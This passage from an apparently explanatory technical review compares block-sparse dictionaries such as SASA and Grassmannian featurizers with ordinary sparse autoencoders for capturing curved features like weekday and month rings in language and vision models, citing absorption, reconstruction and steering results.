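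One block with two perpendicular directions, $u$ and $v$, can represent the whole weekday ring of radius 1. Its code is (0.62, 0.78) for Tuesday and (−0.90, 0.43) for Thursday. Every point on the ring has a code of length 1, so the same block stays active throughout. The code's length measures how strongly a weekday is present, and its direction identifies the day. This meets the definition of compact capture. Adding more directions in the plane would not help, because there is no L1 penalty for them to reduce.

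If we rotate $u$ and $v$ together within the plane and adjust the codes to match, the reconstruction and the length stay the same. The unit is therefore the plane, and neither coordinate is meaningful alone. A ring in a real model may need a larger block, since the cone-shaped rings in GPT-2 span three dimensions.

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, in *Structuring Sparsity*, derive block sparsity from assumptions about the activations. They suppose that an activation is a sum of block contributions plus Gaussian noise, and that each block is either off or has a code drawn evenly from a ball. The most probable code for a given activation is then the one that minimises

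$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big\|x - \sum_g D_g z_g\Big\|^2 + \lambda \times (\text{number of active blocks})$$

These assumptions do not include a curve, however. A ball fills its subspace, whereas a ring is only a thin line within it.

### SASA in two language models

Dalili and Mahdavi built a dictionary of this kind for language models, the Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoder (SASA). Its encoder computes a low-dimensional vector for each group of directions and keeps the groups whose vectors have the largest norms. Training also penalises the sum of the singular values of each group's reconstruction map, which favours groups without unnecessary dimensions.

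They prove that if the data contain a single feature spread evenly over a sphere, and only one group may be active, the best solution under a suitable penalty puts the whole feature in one group. Their result for the L1 penalty was the opposite. They do not prove this for activations that contain several features at once.

The SASA trained for GPT-2 had 4,096 groups of six directions, with 20 groups active at a time. The three kinds of ordinary SAE used for comparison had the same number of directions (24,576) and active values (120), and were trained on the same amount of text.

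| Dictionary | Cross-entropy score | Mean absorption, first letters | Mean absorption, concept families | Automatic interpretation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.6% | 21.7% | 52.7% | 86.3% |
| BatchTopK | 99.7% | 25.3% | 55.2% | 87.7% |
| Matryoshka | 99.6% | 37.5% | 46.4% | 88.4% |
| SASA | 98.7% | 11.3% | 23.9% | 83.2% |

Absorption occurs when the latents that normally represent a property activate weakly or not at all on some inputs, and other latents represent it instead. A latent for words that begin with S might not activate on "snake" because a more specific latent already represents the first letter. SASA has about half as much absorption as the best ordinary SAE, for first letters and for ten families of concepts such as weekdays, colours and countries.

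SASA's advantage is larger and more consistent on the family test than on the first-letter test. But the family test compares whole SASA groups with single latents, and a group of six directions has more chances to pick up part of a family. The first-letter test scores individual numbers for every dictionary, and SASA's advantage there depends on the settings. BatchTopK had slightly less absorption than SASA with 60 active values (9.1% against 10.7%), and TopK had less than SASA with 49,152 directions and 120 active values (13.2% against 16.6%).

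Larger ordinary SAEs may also recover some of what smaller ones lose. Peng and colleagues tracked hierarchies of word prefixes, places and species, and recovery at every level was best with 65,536 or 131,072 latents. In some cases a broad feature faded as the dictionary grew, then returned as it grew further. Dalili and Mahdavi did not test dictionaries that large. But Peng and colleagues studied embedding models, so the same recovery may not occur in GPT-2.

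Dalili and Mahdavi also tested whether the unit that detects a family can be used to identify which member is present. For example, they picked the group that best detected weekday names and trained a linear classifier to name the weekday from the group's six numbers. For ordinary SAEs, the classifier could use up to six latents. Averaged over the ten families, SASA reached 86.2%, against 68.9% for BatchTopK, the best of the others.

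The results depend heavily on the rule for choosing latents, which required a latent to be active on at least half of the family's examples. In a dictionary with one latent for each weekday, none of the seven would qualify, although together they would identify the day perfectly. The test is therefore a good measure of whether one unit represents the whole family, but a poor one of whether the dictionary contains the information. When Dalili and Mahdavi allowed 24 directions, SASA reached 94.8% and BatchTopK reached 86.7%, about the same as SASA with six.

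The clearest example of a curve comes from Mistral 7B, where SASA had 4,096 groups of eight directions. In the group that contributed most to the months, the average codes for each month formed a complete ring in calendar order. Dalili and Mahdavi compared this with the SAE that Engels and colleagues had trained on the same layer. They selected the 77 SAE latents and eight SASA groups that responded to month names. Twelve of the latents and two of the groups dominated the ring.

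SASA organised its directions better than the SAE did, but it did not use fewer of them, since its two groups of eight contain 16 directions. The comparison is also less controlled than the one for GPT-2, because the SAE had twice as many directions, twice as much training text and over three times as many active values.

To test whether Mistral uses these subspaces, Dalili and Mahdavi gave it prompts such as "The class meets on Monday. The class meets on" and intervened at the first "Monday". Removing the weekday group's subspace cut the total probability of weekday names from 90.0% to 45.2%. In the equivalent test for months, the probability fell from 86.1% to 40.9%. Removing other groups or random subspaces of the same size had little effect.

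They also replaced the date word with an unrelated noun and added the group's average vector for months or weekdays, at twice its normal size. The probability of a month name rose from 5.6% to 78.7%, and that of a weekday name from 5.0% to 80.1%. These results show that the subspaces affect the model's predictions, but they don't test whether the model reads a particular month from the ring, because the added vector is a single direction that promotes months in general.

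SASA's groups have two drawbacks. Its cross-entropy score, which measures how much of the model's predictive ability survives when the reconstruction replaces the activation, fell 1.3 points short of perfect, three to four times the shortfall of the ordinary SAEs. Its groups are also harder to label automatically, perhaps because one group can cover several related things. For example, one group in GPT-2 responds to days, months, years and seasons, with a separate region for each.

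### Tests with known curves

Synthetic data provide a more direct test because researchers know which shapes they put in. Fel and colleagues added up known lines, circles, spheres and other shapes and trained three versions of what they call a block-sparse featurizer:

- The vanilla version has separate encoder and decoder weights and keeps the $k$ blocks with the longest codes.
- The Grassmannian version keeps the directions within each block perpendicular and uses the same directions to encode and decode.
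- The Group Lasso version shortens every block's code by a learned amount and switches off the blocks whose codes reach zero.

Each shape's score was the fraction of its variance reconstructed by the block whose activity best predicted the shape's presence. The three versions scored between 0.93 and 0.97, out of a possible 0.99. An ordinary TopK SAE scored about 0.53.

An SAE can't score well on this measure, because its "block" is a single latent. On a ring centred at the origin, one non-negative latent can account for at most a quarter of the variance, however good the dictionary is. The low score reflects the fact that one direction can't represent a curve, but it doesn't show how badly the SAE has spread the curve across its latents.

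Dalili and Mahdavi addressed this by counting the latents an SAE uses for each feature. They built each activation from four of 256 known features, with up to 16 dimensions each. A TopK SAE with 64 active latents used about eight latents for a four-dimensional feature and 32 for a 16-dimensional one. That is two latents per dimension, as expected if each latent covers one sign, as in the ring dictionary with $u$, $-u$, $v$ and $-v$. When they halved the number of active latents, the count for 16-dimensional features jumped to 647, while the count for four-dimensional ones stayed at eight. An ordinary TopK dictionary can therefore represent a low-dimensional feature with few latents, at least on synthetic data, but a researcher still has to find the eight latents that belong together.

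The fairest comparison for a block is thus a group of latents assembled after training. In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) made this comparison on the Manifold Zoo, a synthetic dataset built from 64 line segments and 64 curved shapes, including circles, helices and tori. Each sample is a sum of four of these 128 shapes. They gave the Grassmannian version 256 three-dimensional blocks, with four active at a time, and trained an SAE with the same number of parameters. The table shows the average share of a shape's variance that the best-matching unit recovered.

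| Method | Shapes occur independently | Some shapes tend to occur together |
|---|---|---|
| Single SAE latents | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE latents grouped by ValuePCA | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| SAE latents grouped by partial correlation | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Blocks | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Partial correlation, like the Ising couplings, controls for the other latents. Grouping by it closes about 70% of the gap between single latents and blocks when the shapes are independent, and a little over half when they are not. Both grouping methods rely on which latents are active together, so they can merge two shapes that often occur together. Training with blocks avoids this problem, which is a better reason to use them than the gap with single latents.

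### Blocks that split a curve

A score of 0.77 is low for a test designed to suit blocks. Jerpelea and Ananthram trained ten dictionaries that differed only in their random starting point. Segments, spheres, helices and tori nearly always each ended up in one block, while the other shapes sometimes split between two. Every shape fitted in one block in at least one run.

Changing the number of blocks did not prevent the splits, even when there were exactly as many blocks as shapes. Allowing eight active blocks instead of four made them worse, and every shape was split.

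The splits differ from tiling because the two blocks tend to hold different dimensions of a curve, not different stretches of it. Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 such pairs through training. Both blocks began to specialise in the same shape at about the same time. Their subspaces at first grew more alike, then moved apart until they were nearly perpendicular. Each block probably improves mainly on the samples where it is active, which exaggerates any early difference, but Jerpelea and Ananthram say they do not fully understand the process.

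The proposed repair, Tournament Top-K, goes through each sample's blocks from the longest code to the shortest and skips any block whose subspace overlaps too much with one it has already accepted. Rival blocks then take turns representing the shape, which pushes each to learn all of it. Once their overlap passes a second threshold, the block with more wins keeps the shape permanently. On the harder dataset, this raised the share of well-recovered shapes from 77% to 90%.

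The repair could miss features in real networks, where two different features may have overlapping subspaces because of superposition. The rule would then stop both from being active at once, even if the input contains both.

Another problem is that a three-dimensional block can hold three unrelated one-dimensional features, and Jerpelea and Ananthram saw such mergers. They tried mixing one-, two- and three-dimensional blocks, hoping that training would match each feature to a block of the right size. Selecting blocks by length alone favoured the largest ones, but correcting for size favoured the smallest. A penalty for each dimension and a different activation function also failed. The right assignment would have had a lower loss, but features settled into blocks of the wrong size early in training and could not move without first increasing the loss.

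This matters because many features may need only one direction, as the stability of Peng and colleagues' latents suggests. SASA's penalty on unused dimensions helps only partly. In a synthetic test by Dalili and Mahdavi, groups used 7.1 dimensions for one-dimensional features without the penalty and 4.2 with it.

### How many dimensions a visual concept takes

Most of the evidence for blocks in real models comes from vision. Fel and colleagues compared dictionaries for DINOv3, an image model trained without labels, by description length. Description length is the number of bits needed to record which blocks are active, their codes, the remaining error and a share of the dictionary itself.

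Blocks save bits mainly in recording which directions are active. Identifying 16 active three-dimensional blocks out of 8,192 takes about 164 bits, while identifying 48 active latents out of 24,576 takes about 497, although both activate 48 directions. Larger blocks also reduce the error but require more numbers in each code. For the Grassmannian version, blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest descriptions, which were shorter than those from one-dimensional blocks at every dictionary size and sparsity tested.

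The advantage is less clear for the vanilla version, whose best block size was between one and three. The comparison also held the number of blocks fixed, so a dictionary with three-dimensional blocks had three times as many directions as a one-dimensional one. Description length penalizes those extra directions, but the one-dimensional dictionaries never had more than 64 active latents. Fel and colleagues are more confident in the direction of the effect than in any exact block size.

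They also measured how much of its space a block uses. Even in blocks of 16 dimensions, the average stable rank stayed between two and four. Stable rank is roughly the total variance divided by the variance along the strongest direction, so weak directions add little to it. Effective rank, another measure in the same paper, was about ten for two of the three versions. Two to four is therefore a reasonable estimate of the number of main directions in a typical visual concept, but the concept may well extend into weaker ones.

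### Curve detectors as samples of one curve

Fel and colleagues' most detailed example is InceptionV1, an older image classifier. In 2020, Cammarata and others described neurons in its early layers that respond to curved lines, each over a limited range of orientations. Gorton later trained SAEs on the same model and found latents that filled most of the gaps between those ranges. Together, the neurons and latents span the full circle of orientations.

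When Fel and colleagues showed the model artificial curves rotated through 360°, a single 16-dimensional block stayed active at every orientation. They split the block's output into waves. A wave that repeats every 360° accounted for 59% of the variance, one that repeats every 180° for 18%, and one that repeats every 120° for 12%. This resembles the number helix, which also has several circles of different periods. Some of the original neurons respond to both a curve and the same curve turned by 180°, possibly because their activity follows the 180° wave.

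Any closed curve can be written as a sum of waves, so Fel and colleagues checked whether the second and third waves were artifacts. They passed a pure first wave plus noise through the same block, and the higher waves each received only about 0.04% of the variance. The second and third waves therefore come from the network.

The example also shows why stable rank can be misleading. Each wave occupies a plane, so the first three waves need six dimensions. If each plane's variance is split evenly between its two dimensions, the strongest direction has 29.5% of the total variance, so the stable rank is only about 3.4.

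Fel and colleagues go too far in concluding that the many separate SAE latents are an artifact of the dictionary and not a property of the network, because the network's own neurons also divide up the orientations. A better reading is that InceptionV1 represents orientation along one curve and its neurons each respond to a stretch of it, much as some neurons in Gemma 3 4B respond to limited ranges of the character count. The experiment did not intervene on the block, so it does not show whether later layers depend on the whole curve or on the separate stretches.

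In another experiment, Fel and colleagues started from a known physical variable. They rendered twelve objects with the sun at different positions and searched DINOv3's blocks for ones that followed the lighting. The length of one block's code tracked how much sunlight reached the object, and another block tracked the shadow. Both blocks responded on all twelve objects, so they represent lighting rather than a particular shape. But brightness is a single quantity, so an ordinary latent might track it just as well, and the paper does not report that comparison.

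Jerpelea and Ananthram got less tidy results when they trained blocks on DINOv3 and on CLIP, a model that links images with text. Most features were spread across several blocks, and they had to remove quite a few blocks at once to see an effect on a chosen set of features.

Fel and colleagues suspect that block sparsity would suit language and video poorly, because features there may be hierarchical or depend on time. SASA's results show that blocks can be useful in language models, but its higher reconstruction error is consistent with that suspicion.

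### Quadratic latents and local regions

A dictionary can also have larger units without using blocks. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (Dooms and Gauderis, 2025) uses latents that each multiply two linear functions of the activation $x$. The dictionary reconstructs the products of all pairs of coordinates, $xx^{\top}$, instead of $x$ itself. Dooms and Gauderis object to methods that force features into a few dimensions, since neural representations typically span all the dimensions available. In a later paper, *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026), each latent can combine several products.

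A ring shows what this adds. The quantity

$$(u \cdot x)^2 + (v \cdot x)^2$$

equals the squared radius at every point of a ring centred at the origin, so one quadratic latent can detect that some weekday is present. No linear latent can do this. To identify the day, the dictionary needs further latents, such as $(u \cdot x)^2 - (v \cdot x)^2$ and $2(u \cdot x)(v \cdot x)$. These trace a circle at twice the original angle, which still gives each of the seven days its own position. The quadratic design thus separates detecting a curve from locating a point on it, as a block does, but it can take several latents to do both.

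*From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen et al., 2026) instead divides activation space into regions. Its method, a mixture of factor analyzers, describes each region by a centre and a few directions in which activations vary around it. A long curve might pass through several regions, each approximating a stretch of it by a flat patch. According to *Through the LENS* (2026), which extends the method to models that process both images and text, Shafran and colleagues showed that the regions can be used to locate concepts and steer language models.

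The method assigns an activation to one region, with weights that express uncertainty about which one. But representing "Tuesday" in a French sentence about a meeting would require several features at once. The mixture scored only 0.38 on Fel and colleagues' synthetic sums, but 0.88 when they added the contributions of its subspaces instead of averaging them. The subspaces were evidently useful, but averaging was the wrong way to combine them for this data. Because the test data were built from sums, we can't tell from this result which method better describes a real network.

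### The curve inside the block

A block identifies a flat subspace, but a researcher still has to find and interpret the curve inside it. Dalili and Mahdavi acknowledge that a learned subspace does not come with meaningful coordinates and that they often relied on inspecting it by hand. Fel and colleagues apply principal component analysis to each block's output before interpreting it.

Even principal components may not be enough to describe the points in a block. In an experiment with the image generator SDXL, Fel and colleagues found a block for pretzels and changed the picture by setting the block to different points it normally reaches. In a follow-up with hats, men and cups of coffee, the points in each block lay on a curved surface, so the researchers fitted a flexible grid to each surface and steered across it. Neighbouring grid points produced similar pictures, but the grids' axes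 had no clear meaning.

A curve is still far easier to find in three or six dimensions than in the thousands of dimensions of a residual stream. The larger difficulty is that a block may not contain a curve. A three-dimensional block could contain a cone of weekdays, several unrelated directions, or part of a shape that continues in another block. Engels and colleagues' reducibility tests could help distinguish these cases.

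A block also does not show whether the points between known values mean anything. Seven separate weekday states and a continuous ring occupy the same plane, and a block represents both equally well. If Gupta and colleagues are right about weekdays, a block would show the order of the days, which a list of seven latents does not show, but it would also include many points that the model never uses.

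Blocks might help most with explaining computations, but researchers have done little to test this use. In the line-breaking task, one six-dimensional block could represent the character count and another the line width. The 100 interactions assumed earlier for each boundary head would then reduce to 36 numbers in a 6-by-6 matrix, which should show the rotation that Gurnee and colleagues found. The experiments with SASA and block-sparse featurizers do not trace a computation from one block to another. A simpler first step would be to rotate the code inside SASA's month group from March to June and check whether Mistral's answer to a calendar question moves by three months.
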